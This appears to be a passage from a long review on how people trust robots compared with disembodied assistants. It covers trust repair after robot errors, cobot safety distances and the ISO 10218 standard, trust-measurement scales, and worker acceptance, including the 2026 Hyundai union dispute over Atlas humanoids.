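| Therapy exercises with students | Robot or chatbot | 2 weeks | Intimacy rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot | Yes, but intimacy isn't trust |

The experiment by Van Maris and colleagues is the best test here because it tracked trust in both kinds of agent over the same period. The proposal correctly predicted how trust in the robot would change and that people would grow more comfortable with it, but it wrongly predicted that trust in the virtual agent would fall. The Replika result is weaker evidence against the proposal because it comes from only 25 users of a companion chatbot, and people who choose such a chatbot and keep talking to it for 12 weeks probably like it more than most people would. None of these studies tested embedded AI.

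The proposal also uses "trust" to mean different things. Some of the research behind it measured liking or general impressions, which may change at a different speed from willingness to depend on an agent. Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *What's on your mind?*, separated cognitive trust, the belief that an agent is competent and reliable, from affective trust, the belief that it cares. In their study, 40 people held three conversations about personal concerns with a social robot called Navel, which interpreted symbols on cards for them. Cognitive trust formed early, while affective trust grew gradually. A warmer manner, with facial expressions and references to earlier conversations, increased both kinds of trust.

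People could therefore keep growing fonder of a robot for weeks after they have made up their minds about its competence. Measured trust would then rise or stay level depending on whether the questionnaire measures affection or perceived competence. The robot's quality also matters, because people who learn that it can't understand them have good reason to trust it less, whatever the average trend for robots.

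### When the agent fails

*Embodiment Effects in Interactions with Failing Robots* (Kontogiorgos, van Waveren and colleagues, 2020) compared people's responses to a failing robot and a failing smart speaker. According to Andriella and colleagues, trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two, but people were more willing to continue using the robot after failures. Embodiment seems to have helped acceptance more than trust, and people may keep using a robot they like or find interesting even when they have noticed its mistakes. Similarly, people trusted Salem's faulty robot less but obeyed it nearly as much.

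A body also changes how people react when an agent fails. In a companion study, *Behavioural Responses to Robot Conversational Failures*, Kontogiorgos, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that people reacted more with their gaze when a human-like robot failed and more through speech when a smart speaker did. A robot with a camera might use these glances to detect its mistakes, which could help it recover sooner.

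The stroke patients were about as likely to tolerate failures from the robot as from the computer. Five of the nine who used the robot, Pepper, tolerated them, as did four of the seven who used the computer. One Pepper user remarked that "humans also have bugs", while another complained that it was wrong too often.

Looking human may slow the loss of trust even without a robot's body. Ewart de Visser and colleagues reported in 2016 that people's trust fell less after errors when an automated adviser was more human-like. They compared a computer, an animated avatar and a human, so they tested appearance and did not directly test physical embodiment. In Onnasch and Hildebrandt's study, by contrast, people's trusting behaviour fell more steeply when the cobot had a face. The results may conflict because the tasks differed. People may forgive an adviser that seems to be making an effort, whereas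 a face on a robot arm doesn't help it do its work.

### Apologies, denials and promises

De Visser and colleagues also found that human-like attempts to repair trust largely removed the differences between their agents. If that applies to robots, a well-chosen apology could be a simple substitute for a human-like design.

In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested three ways a robot might repair trust after a mistake. The 400 participants worked online in a virtual warehouse, where a robot brought them ten boxes and they checked each serial number against a monitor. They lost a point for approving a wrong box or rejecting a right one, and the highest scorers won five dollars. In four groups, the robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. Depending on the group, it responded to each error by apologising, promising to do better,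 denying that it had picked the wrong box, or saying nothing. In the fifth group, the robot made no errors.

How well apologies and denials worked depended on how much of a mind people thought the robot had. Before the task, Esterwood and Robert measured how capable people thought the robot was of feeling emotions and forming intentions. They had reasoned that an apology seems insincere from a machine that can't feel regret. People disagree about what the same robot can feel, which could explain why earlier studies of robot apologies had mixed results. Andriella and colleagues suspect that a physical body may make a robot seem more capable of feeling. If so, an apology from a robot in the room might work differently than one from a smart speaker. The experiment didn't test this because its warehouse robot existed only on a screen.

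The type of mistake may matter as well. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment at a Danish campus in which a robot was programmed to damage people's trust and then try to restore it. Moral trust, which concerns whether the robot is honest and well-meaning, fell significantly. Trust in its performance also changed, but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Overall trust rose again after the repair. The analysis covers only 14 people, because the researchers excluded ten whose sessions had real technical problems. Everyone went through the same stages, so some of the recovery might have happened without any repair.

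### When people should be slow to lose trust

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish an agent's trustworthiness from people's trust in it and from their trusting behaviour. A robot's apology can change people's trust and behaviour without making the robot more trustworthy, so repairing trust isn't always good for the user.

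Suppose a man sorts his household waste correctly 80 per cent of the time, and an assistant that advises him is right 95 per cent of the time but makes an obvious mistake on the first day. He would stop using a speaker at once, but he follows a robot's advice for another 40 decisions. He gets about six more of them right than he would have alone (40 × 0.15). If a faulty update had reduced the assistant's accuracy to 60 per cent, he would have got about eight fewer right (40 × 0.20). Eight extra mistakes could be dangerous if the advice were about medicines.

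Patience also helps when an agent can improve. Esterwood and Robert point out that early errors often lead people to abandon a robot, so they never benefit from what it learns later. People who keep using a robot after a failure, as in the comparison with the smart speaker, have a chance to see that the problem is gone.

The warehouse robot's accuracy, however, stayed at 70 per cent whether it apologised, made a promise or kept quiet, and its denials were false. Anyone whose trust recovered because of what it said had learned nothing new about its accuracy. They would have benefited more from hearing that about three boxes in ten would be wrong and that they should keep checking the serial numbers.

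## Trust in collaborative robots that share a workspace

A disembodied assistant can injure someone only indirectly, through bad advice, but a cobot can hit the person beside it. That person has to trust it not to hurt them, as well as to do its job properly. These two kinds of trust can develop at different speeds. In *Filtering Touch*, an ethnography of factory work with industrial robots, operators described hesitating at first to move into a cobot's path. One said he soon stopped thinking about the danger. Operators took longer to trust the quality of the cobot's work, partly because they could be blamed if it swabbed a mould badly and defects appeared later.

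One operator thought robots were more "aware of you" than other machines, which would keep closing on his hand if he put it in the way. That belief is reasonable only if the collaborative robot's safety system works.

### How engineers make a cobot safe

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists four types of collaborative operation. In one of the two simplest, the robot stands still while a person is in its workspace; in the other, the person guides its arm by hand. The remaining two let the robot keep working near people. According to *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), one of these, speed and separation monitoring, doesn't allow contact, while the other, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force and pressure.

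In speed and separation monitoring, laser scanners, cameras or other sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can touch it. Engineers calculate a protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula, which in simplified form is:

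Protective distance = human travel + robot travel before braking + braking distance + margins

The safety margins cover how far a hand could reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and uncertainty about where the person and the robot are. If the system doesn't measure how fast people are moving, engineers assume they walk at 1.6 metres per second.

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to slow to a stop at a constant rate.

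| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Braking distance | 0.5 (average speed) × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Margins | assumed | 0.20 |
| Protective distance | | 1.09 |

The worker's movement accounts for more than half of the total, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than its speed. Doubling both times would add 0.89 metres, while doubling the robot's speed would add only 0.25 metres if it could still stop as quickly.

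Published examples vary widely for the same reason. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of 0.236 metres for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, while Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate 2.922 metres for an arm at half that speed. Neither distance includes sensor margins. The robot has about a tenth of a second to react and stop in the first example, but the numbers in the second imply a full second. The shorter distance is optimistic because it seems to leave out the time a sensor needs to detect the person. If detection took another tenth of a second, the person and the robot could together cover another 0.66 metres.

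Long safety distances reduce output, since the robot must slow down or stop whenever someone walks past. Many sensors also treat a driverless cart like a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose thermal cameras to tell them apart, which could more than halve the distance the robot has to keep from a cart. They also cite a sorting task that took 10 per cent less time when the safety zones grew and shrank with the speeds of the robot and the worker. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), some methods that track people continuously let a robot keep working with someone only about 20 centimetres away.

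Power and force limiting relies on keeping any contact mild enough to be safe. The permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and shape and on which part of a person's body it could hit. The robot may knock an arm that is free to move away or trap a hand against a table, and engineers consider both cases. Rounded edges and soft surfaces reduce the risk from both. Engineers typically set one constant speed that would be safe in the worst possible collision, which lengthens every work cycle.

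Workers need to know which safety method their cobot uses. A cobot that relies on power and force limiting may bump into someone even when it is working as designed, so a worker who expects it never to touch her is trusting it to do something it wasn't built to do.

### What the 2025 standard changed

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper and the space around the robot. The 2011 edition listed the four collaborative methods but gave little detail. In 2016, a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the formula for the separation distance and limits on contact.

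Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared these documents with the 2025 edition and concluded that Part 2 fully absorbed ISO/TS 15066. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* also lists content from the specification among the additions to Part 1. However, ISO's web page for Part 2 (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complementary standard, so ISO may not have withdrawn it.

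Not all the parts taken over are formally binding. The distance formula is now in a binding annex, while the pressure and force limits for 29 body regions are in an informative annex, which is formally guidance. But the main text refers to those limits and requires companies that install robots to measure the forces and pressures of any contact.

The 2025 edition also requires a cybersecurity assessment, because someone who broke into a robot's controls could switch off its safety functions. The edition divides robots into two classes for functional safety and requires much more detailed instruction manuals. Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra measurement and paperwork to raise engineering costs, which could discourage companies from using cobots where people and robots don't need to share a space.

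The standard doesn't cover consumer products, such as a companion robot at home, or service robots that the public can approach, such as a talking robot in a hospital lobby. It limits only physical harm, so a robot that meets every limit may still frighten the person beside it.

### Measuring trust in a cobot

In *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration*, Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2015) first asked 21 people at Cranfield University what affected their trust in robots. The participants took steel pipes from a small robot and then from a larger one, and discussed each robot in a short interview. All 21 mentioned how the robots moved, 20 mentioned the reliability of the robot and its gripper, and 17 mentioned their own safety, mainly the fear of being hit. Most had felt intimidated by the larger robot's size before they worked with it. Eleven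 said that knowing about safety features such as the laser scanner made them trust the robots more.

The researchers turned these themes into 24 statements, such as "I was comfortable the robot would not hurt me". They asked 155 people to rate the statements on a five-point scale after working with one of three industrial robots. They dropped statements that fitted poorly with the rest and used a statistical method to group the others by how people had answered. This left ten statements in three groups. The last column shows how consistently people answered the statements in each group, where 1 is the maximum.

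| Factor | Statements | What they cover | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe co-operation | 4 | Feeling safe, not expecting injury, not feeling intimidated by the robot's size | 0.80 |
| Robot and gripper reliability | 4 | Whether the gripper will hold on to parts, and whether the robot will do its job | 0.71 |
| Motion and pick-up speed | 2 | Unease about how the robot moves and how fast it grips | 0.61 |

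No statement about the robot's appearance remained in the final set. Charalambous and colleagues suggest that people see industrial robots as tools, which would fit the finding that a decorative face doesn't increase trust in a cobot. But only one of the original 24 statements was about the design of the robot in front of the participants, so this was a weak test of whether appearance affects trust.

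Few of the scale's ten statements would make sense for a chatbot, which has no gripper, size or motion, so the scale can't be used to compare trust in a cobot with trust in a disembodied assistant. The scale's user guide warns that a total close to the maximum of 50 may mean the worker relies on the robot too much.

*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* used an adapted version of the scale and found a very high consistency of 0.95. People may therefore have been giving one overall impression of the robot rather than three separate judgements.

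Physiological measures can track people continuously, unlike a questionnaire completed afterwards. Researchers often record heart-rate variability, the small differences in the time between heartbeats, which tend to shrink under strain. They also measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment that recorded 50 people's brain activity, skin conductance, breathing and eye movements. In *PPTP* (2025), researchers tried to predict trust from such signals, recorded as 30 people took turns with a robot arm to stack blocks. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) examines signs of trust in people's behaviour.

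None of these signals measures trust directly. A racing heart may come from fear of the robot, a hard task or effort. Researchers still need a separate measure of trust to check what the signal means.

Another way to measure trust is to count how often people take over from the robot, although an intervention may be a sensible response to a real mistake. To find out whether workers' trust is warranted, researchers would have to count necessary and unnecessary interventions separately.

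### Speed, distance and signals

A faster robot can produce more, but it may also be more alarming. Bassi, Orso and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, reviewed 46 studies of stress and mental workload. They identified the cobot's speed, its closeness to the person, the system's ease of use and the task's complexity as among the main influences. In one of the studies, people worked in virtual reality near a robot that moved at either 750 or 1,400 millimetres per second, along either regular or erratic paths.

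*Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) cites one study in which people trusted a faster robot more and another in which high speed increased people's physiological arousal. Both results could hold for the same robot, since a worker may see a fast arm as more capable and still tense up when it swings past her. An open workspace also increased trust in construction robots, perhaps because it gave people room to get out of the way.

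Smooth, predictable motion seems to help people trust these robots. Several of the people interviewed at Cranfield had expected industrial robots to be fast and jerky, and were surprised by how smoothly these moved. They also said the gripper's speed left them enough time to react.

Signals can also make the work more predictable, although they may slow it down. In *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) had 79 students do two tasks with the cobot Sawyer. In the first, the students and the robot took turns building a tower of blocks, and signals showed the students when it was their turn. In the second, the students and the robot moved a ball along a path by pulling on strings, and signals showed the students which way to pull. In one version of this task, a red circle on the screen showed where the ball should go next.

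| Signal | Tower: minutes | Tower: felt comfortable | Ball: minutes | Ball: felt comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 53% | 2.05 | 33% |
| Sound | 2.62 | 60% | 1.85 | 53% |
| Visual | 2.87 | 46% | 1.70 | 43% |
| Sound and visual | 3.05 | 65% | 1.57 | 58% |
| Red circle | (not tested) | | 1.23 | 77% |

The combined signals made more people comfortable with the tower task, but people given these signals took about 30 per cent longer than people given none. A factory would have to weigh the extra comfort against the lost time. In the ball task, where the person and the robot had to move together, the red circle was associated with the fastest work and the most comfort.

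The second result is less certain because every student went through the signals in the same fixed order. If that was the order in the table, practice alone could have made them faster at the ball task each time. Practice can't explain the tower results, because students became slower at that task.

Students were most comfortable with the red circle, but it also produced the highest average on a stress index based on heart rate, significantly higher than the ordinary visual signals did. Biton and colleagues suggest that this activation may reflect the demands of the task rather than harmful stress. Someone looking only at heart rate might have concluded that the red circle made people uneasy about the robot. The study measured trust only as part of a combined rating of interaction quality, so how much the signals changed trust itself is unclear.

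### Students and experienced workers

Most people in these experiments don't work with robots for a living. The studies that Bassi and colleagues reviewed had 1,031 participants, of whom 436 were students or researchers and only 61 were identified as workers. The studies didn't give occupations for about half of them. Only two of the 46 studies took place in real workplaces.

Workers differ from these participants in ways that could affect trust. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that machinery manufacturing workers in the United States are 44.7 years old on average. In the studies that gave an age, participants were about 29. Older people tend to trust automation and robots less, so experiments with students may overestimate how much workers will trust a cobot at first.

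A short experiment with beginners could exaggerate the importance of fear and reveal little about the concerns that remain after months of work with a collaborative robot. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, 32 people who had never used a robot arm took apart a model of an electric car battery with a simulated collaborative robot. Beginners like these may still worry about collisions, which the factory operators in *Filtering Touch* soon stopped doing.

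People who know cobots well seem to trust them mainly as tools. In the expert survey *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture*, the highest of 14 average ratings was 4.10, for cobots' ability to follow instructions exactly. Ratings of cobots as good teammates were below 3.30.

A direct comparison is still needed, with students and experienced workers doing the same task with the same robot. Charalambous and colleagues tested only students and university staff, and they called for others to validate their scale with people who understand industrial robots. Biton and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not apply to experienced workers.

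### A robotic crane on a screen and in virtual reality

Testing whether an industrial robot's body affects trust requires comparing the robot with the same agent in a less embodied form. *Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality* (Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with a simulated warehouse, where 119 participants checked whether packages contained the right item. Some used a computer with a mouse. Others wore a virtual reality headset and handled the objects with motion controllers, so the robot, an automated crane, seemed to share their space.

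The crane fetched each package, and the participant viewed its contents through an unreliable scanner and made a first decision. The crane then sounded an alarm if it classified the item as wrong, and the participant could change the decision. Participants earned a bonus for quick, correct work. Everyone completed four blocks of 24 orders, in which the crane was right 100, 91, 75 or 50 per cent of the time. The experiment also varied embodiment.

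Reliability clearly affected whether people sent packages when the crane was silent and rejected them when it sounded the alarm. The researchers found no such effect of embodiment. This supports the view that performance matters more than a body, but it doesn't show that embodiment had no effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, even an observed difference of zero would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.36 standard deviations on either side.

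The researchers also counted how often people seemed to accept the crane's judgement automatically, which they defined as scanning and completing an order in under two seconds. This became more common over time, and the increase looked larger in virtual reality. In their conclusion, they call this difference statistically significant, but the p-value in the results section is 0.07, above the usual threshold. The published test also implies that the analysis included only about 27 of the 119 people. One group used a mouse and the other used motion controllers, so some of the difference in speed could come from the equipment. The result is very weak evidence that embodiment encourages overtrust, though it is a reason to test the idea.

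The participants also knew that the virtual reality crane could not injure them, even if it seemed close. The experiment therefore tested whether people trusted the crane's judgement, not whether they trusted it to avoid hurting them. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with a physical robot.

Industrial research rarely compares cobots directly with disembodied assistants. The studies that Bassi and colleagues describe mostly compare working with a cobot to working alone, with a human partner, or with the same cobot at a different speed or level of autonomy. A practical reason is that a factory that needs a robot arm, for example to hold a pipe while a worker attaches the fittings, cannot use a chatbot instead.

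Cobot studies that don't compare the robot with a screen-based assistant can't show whether its body makes workers trust it more, though they can still help a factory decide how fast the robot should move and how it should signal. The effect of the body matters for the parts of a cobot's job that don't need an arm, such as giving instructions or warning about a defect. A factory could test this effect by having the same program give the same warnings through either the cobot or a tablet on the workbench.

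## How factory workers accept or resist collaborative robots

A worker can trust a cobot not to hit her and to pack boxes correctly, but still not want it in her factory because she thinks it will take her job. The better it packs, the more reason she has to worry. Laboratory experiments rarely capture this conflict, because participants don't lose their jobs when a robot does a task well.

Acceptance is also hard to observe in a factory, because an operator who works beside a cobot every shift may only be following her supervisor's orders. The dieters who kept using the robot Autom at home after the study period ended, by contrast, were free to stop. To find out whether an operator accepts a cobot, researchers have to ask her or look at what she does when she has a choice, such as whether she volunteers for the robot's station or asks to leave it.

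*Friend or Foe?* (2020) argues that collaboration between people and robots can succeed only if workers are willing to accept it, and that researchers had yet to properly investigate how assembly workers view it. Much of the fieldwork since then has been narrow. Trinkwalder (2025), for example, interviewed 27 employees and managers and carried out eight observations, all at one healthcare company in Germany.

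### Baxter in three factories

Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, studied three American plants that were among the first to own a cobot. The robot was Baxter, the tall humanoid model that later coached the Air Force cadets. It cost about $25,000 and had two arms and a screen that showed eyes. At one plant it put stacks of medical cups into a bagging machine, and at another it loaded plastic tubes into a processing machine. The third plant, which made office furniture, was retraining its Baxter to pack brackets and other hardware.

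Each company had owned its robot for four to eight months. Sauppé spent seven days at the plants, and the researchers interviewed 17 people for about half an hour each.

| Role | People interviewed | Contact with Baxter | How they tended to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 3 | Worked beside it and fixed simple problems | A partner, friend or child |
| Maintenance staff | 8 | Installed, programmed and repaired it | Equipment |
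| Managers | 6 | Decided to buy it, and sometimes helped with faults | Equipment |

One operator called Baxter a "work partner", another called it a "friend", and colleagues joked that it was one operator's son. Operators also complained about Baxter in personal terms. One wrote on a time sheet that it had not been "a team player" that day, and another compared working with it to babysitting grandchildren. Maintenance staff and managers were more likely than operators to call it "monotonous" or "error prone".

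All three groups were talking about the same model of robot, so its body can't explain why they saw it differently. Sauppé and Mutlu think the reason was that managers and maintenance staff were disappointed. Demonstrations had led them to expect a robot that could sense its surroundings, but it couldn't do so quickly and reliably enough, so they had to arrange everything around it in fixed positions. The operators knew little about why this was necessary. Time spent with the robot may matter just as much. Operators sometimes worked whole shifts with Baxter and no other operator nearby, whereas maintenance staff often saw it because something had gone wrong.

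The evidence about operators is thin. There were only three, two of them from the same plant and none from the plant that made medical cups, and one supplied more than half of the longer operator quotations. The study shows that some people form a social relationship with a factory robot, but not how common this is.

Workers who treat a robot as a friend do not necessarily rely on it. The operator who seemed fondest of the robot Baxter wanted someone to watch it during bathroom breaks, "like he's a kid". Operators also learned to listen to the robot while they did other work, because silence could mean it had stopped. This caution was sensible because Baxter often made mistakes.

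Baxter's eyes made some people more confident. The eyes turned in the direction the arms were moving, and the face looked surprised when someone entered the robot's workspace. A manager said this helped new employees predict what Baxter would do, which fits the later experiments in which a cobot's eyes helped people when they showed where its arm was going. One maintenance worker said the eyes made Baxter seem smart, "Like he knows what he's doing", but they were on a screen and couldn't see anything. Sauppé and Mutlu warn that social features can create false expectations that put workers at risk, and that a robot shouldn't seem safer than it is.

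### Working with a robot under instruction

The plants in Sauppé and Mutlu's study assigned operators to work with the Baxter robot, some of them every day, so the study can't show how many would have chosen it over a human partner or working alone.

All of the operators became interested in the robot, including some who had been reluctant to work with it. They asked maintenance staff questions and suggested changes to the robot's programming and to the layout of the workstation. Nobody seems to have required this of them, so their suggestions are better evidence of acceptance than the hours they spent with the robot. But someone who has to work with a clumsy robot has a good reason to want it improved, whether or not she is glad to have it.

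Operators also had little control over a machine that affected their results. Each had to meet a production quota, and one described the stress of days when Baxter's mistakes meant that neither operator nor robot produced enough. Operators could reset the robot but hadn't learned to program it. When it stopped for no clear reason, they had to find a maintenance worker, who often couldn't tell what was wrong either. Maintenance staff wanted Baxter to talk so that it could explain its faults, while operators mainly wanted small talk. One operator said human partners were quicker and provided company, but also enjoyed working beside Baxter on a quiet day.

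### What managers think workers need

In an online survey, 81 managers and production planners at German manufacturers imagined that they were responsible for introducing a cobot at a fictional company. They rated how important each of a long list of factors would be to a successful introduction, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table shows a selection.

| Factor | Average importance |
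|---|---|
| Occupational safety | 4.83 |
| Reliability of the cobot | 4.81 |
| Employees feel informed | 4.75 |
| Suitable division of tasks | 4.60 |
| Employees don't fear losing their jobs | 4.59 |
| Employees trust the cobot once it is running | 4.48 |
| Employees support its introduction | 4.16 |
| The cobot's speed suits the employee | 4.15 |
| Unions take part in the introduction | 3.53 |
| Employees see the cobot as a colleague | 2.91 |
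| The cobot has a human-like name | 2.31 |
| The cobot has a human-like design | 2.15 |

The managers rated safety, reliability and job security far above any aspect of the robot's appearance. The order within the top group means little because the averages are so close. The gap of more than two points between fear of job loss and human-like design is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

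The researchers who ran the survey suspected that managers underestimated how much a likeable design or a name could increase trust. But the managers may have been partly right, because in the experiments with the cobot Sawyer, a decorative face didn't increase trust and may have reduced it.

These ratings come from managers, not operators, and only 21 of the 81 respondents had practical experience of introducing a cobot. The managers' answers may also reflect their own responsibilities. For example, a manager may be legally responsible for an injury, but an operator may care just as much about being able to slow the robot down.

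The respondents thought it very important that employees feel informed, but only moderately important that unions be involved. Workers might not accept this distinction, because a company can inform them about a robot and still make the decision alone, but may have to share the decision if it negotiates with a union.

### Why jobs may matter more than the robot's form

A robot's appearance mostly affects how workers feel while they stand next to it. It can make its movements less alarming or a long shift less lonely. But what the robot can do and how the employer uses it, rather than how it looks, determine whether the company still needs the operator next year, how fast she has to work and who gets blamed for a faulty batch.

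Research in hospitals supports this argument. Sauppé and Mutlu describe a 2008 study by Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi of robots that delivered supplies. Staff with less demanding jobs benefited from the robots' help and viewed them more positively. Staff in busier surroundings found them a burden, because the robots couldn't recognise when people were busy and adapt.

Working with robots doesn't necessarily remove the fear of being replaced by them. In one survey, people who worked with robots saw significantly more advantages in them than people with no such experience did, but they also thought their own tasks were easier to automate and rated the threat to jobs higher. The robots may not have caused this worry, since companies tend to install them where tasks are easy to automate.

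A cobot's usefulness can increase or reduce workers' acceptance of it. An operator with a sore back may welcome a cobot that lifts heavy parts, provided she expects to keep her job. If she expects to lose her job, any improvement in the cobot is unwelcome. In trust experiments, by contrast, participants nearly always welcome a more reliable agent.

### Hyundai's union and the humanoid Atlas

In the clearest recent example of resistance, workers opposed a robot they hadn't yet worked beside. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group unveiled the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai planned to use humanoids at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and later at all its production sites.

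Hyundai's South Korean union responded within weeks. In a letter to members, it predicted "employment shocks" and insisted that no such robot could enter the workplace without a union-management agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan, sees threat to jobs* (2026). In a statement reported in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026), the union described the robots as "aimed at cutting labor costs". It also called Atlas "unwelcome from the workers' perspective" whatever the circumstances, according to Asia Business Daily.

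Making Atlas safer, more reliable or more pleasant to look at would not have answered any of these objections.

In its annual wage talks, the union then also demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that more than 86 per cent of its roughly 40,000 members voted in June to strike. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, puts the vote at 92 per cent and writes that workers wanted a veto over the robots. Both figures could be correct if Lee counted all members and Stan counted only those who voted, which would imply a turnout of about 93 per cent.

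News reports disagree about the reason for the strikes that followed. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) describes a partial strike on 15 July as the car industry's first stoppage over humanoids. However, *Hyundai Motor begins three-day strike after wage talks fail* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) dates the walkout from 13 July and lists the demands as a higher bonus, a pay rise and a later retirement age, with job security in the age of AI as background. *Hyundai Motor workers to extend strikes for higher wages* (The Korea Times, 2026) also treats the dispute as one about pay. Hyundai took a similar position, pointing out that the first Atlas robots would go only to the American plant, in 2028, according to *Hyundai says the introduction of humanoid robots is unrelated to striking workers* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

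The union's demands clearly concerned robots, among other things, so it is an overstatement to call this simply a strike against robots. Members voted on all the demands together, and it is impossible to tell from the vote how many would have given up wages over Atlas alone. Hyundai's account is also incomplete, because the union had explicitly raised job protection in the talks.

The strikes totaled 60 hours and included the union's first full-day walkout in ten years. Industry sources cited in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) estimated that the strikes reduced Hyundai's output by about 55,200 vehicles. Hyundai and the union reached a preliminary deal on 25 August.

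| Issue | What the union sought | What the deal provided |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A rise, and a bonus equal to 30 per cent of the company's net profit | 100,000 won more a month, a bonus of at least 400 per cent of monthly pay, and further payments |
| Retirement | A higher retirement age | An increase from 60 if the law changes |
| AI and robots | Guaranteed employment, and no robots without the union's agreement | Discussions about employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses |

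The deal also included 500 new technical jobs by the end of 2028. On robots, AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) describes only an agreement to discuss employment. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects, but the union apparently did not win the veto or the guarantee it had asked for.

On 31 August, 61.55 per cent of those who voted approved the deal, Herald Economy reports in *Hyundai Motor and its union finally settle this year's wage talks* (2026). That was 19,183 people, or about 48 per cent of all members. Their votes should not be counted as acceptance of Atlas, because many may have voted for the money after weeks of strikes. The union estimated that the package was worth around 40 million won (close to 29,000 dollars) to each member.

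Hyundai said after the deal that both sides regarded robotics and physical AI as essential to the company's future. This is management's summary of a shared position, so it doesn't show what assembly-line workers think. A union can also agree that its employer needs robots to survive and still want a guarantee that nobody will lose a job because of them.

Hyundai has continued with its plans, and in September it fully opened a centre in Georgia for training and testing Atlas, which had begun pilot operations in June. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reports that the group plans to use about 25,000 of the robots on Hyundai and Kia production lines worldwide over the next few years. Boston Dynamics and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will also test Atlas from 2027, according to Kwon (2026), in *Hyundai's Atlas goes to a semiconductor factory*. These plans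 and trials are evidence of what companies want from humanoids, but they can't yet show whether people who spend months beside one will come to accept it, as Baxter's operators seem to have done, or only put up with it.

### Is the fear specific to robots?

If workers resist robots mainly because they fear losing their jobs, they should also resist other threats to those jobs, including AI software that has no body. The Hyundai dispute offers some support for this. The union's demand referred to AI in general rather than humanoids. Its January letter also attacked Hyundai for moving production to the United States and argued that the new Georgia factory was already threatening jobs at two Korean plants. The union objected to the factory for much the same reason it objected to robots, even though the factory has nothing to do with how people respond to a robot's face or arms.

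Workers have also gone on strike over software. Hollywood screenwriters stopped work in 2023 partly to demand limits on the studios' use of generative AI, which can draft a script but has no body. Neither case shows how strong the fear is, and a union's demands may differ from its members' views. But together they make it unlikely that people fear being replaced only by machines with bodies.

Much of the software on factory floors poses a smaller threat to workers than Atlas because it helps them do a task instead of doing it for them. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Worker assistance systems* predicts that systems that show operators digital assembly instructions or help them diagnose faults will mainly complement operators. It also warns that executives and users see these systems differently, and that companies risk poor results if they ignore the users' view. An operator may feel relaxed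 about a tablet that tells her which screw to fit because she still has to fit it, whereas a robot with hands might fit it for her.

A body affects workers' fear of being replaced partly because it determines which jobs an agent can take. A humanoid robot competes more directly than a chatbot with someone who assembles cars, while a chatbot is the greater threat to someone who answers customers' emails. A survey that found car workers more afraid of robots than of software therefore wouldn't show that they object to bodies themselves. To test that, researchers would need to describe a robot and a program that would each eliminate the same number of the same jobs, then ask which one people opposed more.

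A robot's body could also make it easier for workers to organise resistance. Hyundai's union can threaten to keep Atlas robots out of the factory because people will notice when they arrive, and both sides can count them. Software can take over part of a job through an update that few people notice, so workers may have less chance to object before it is in use.
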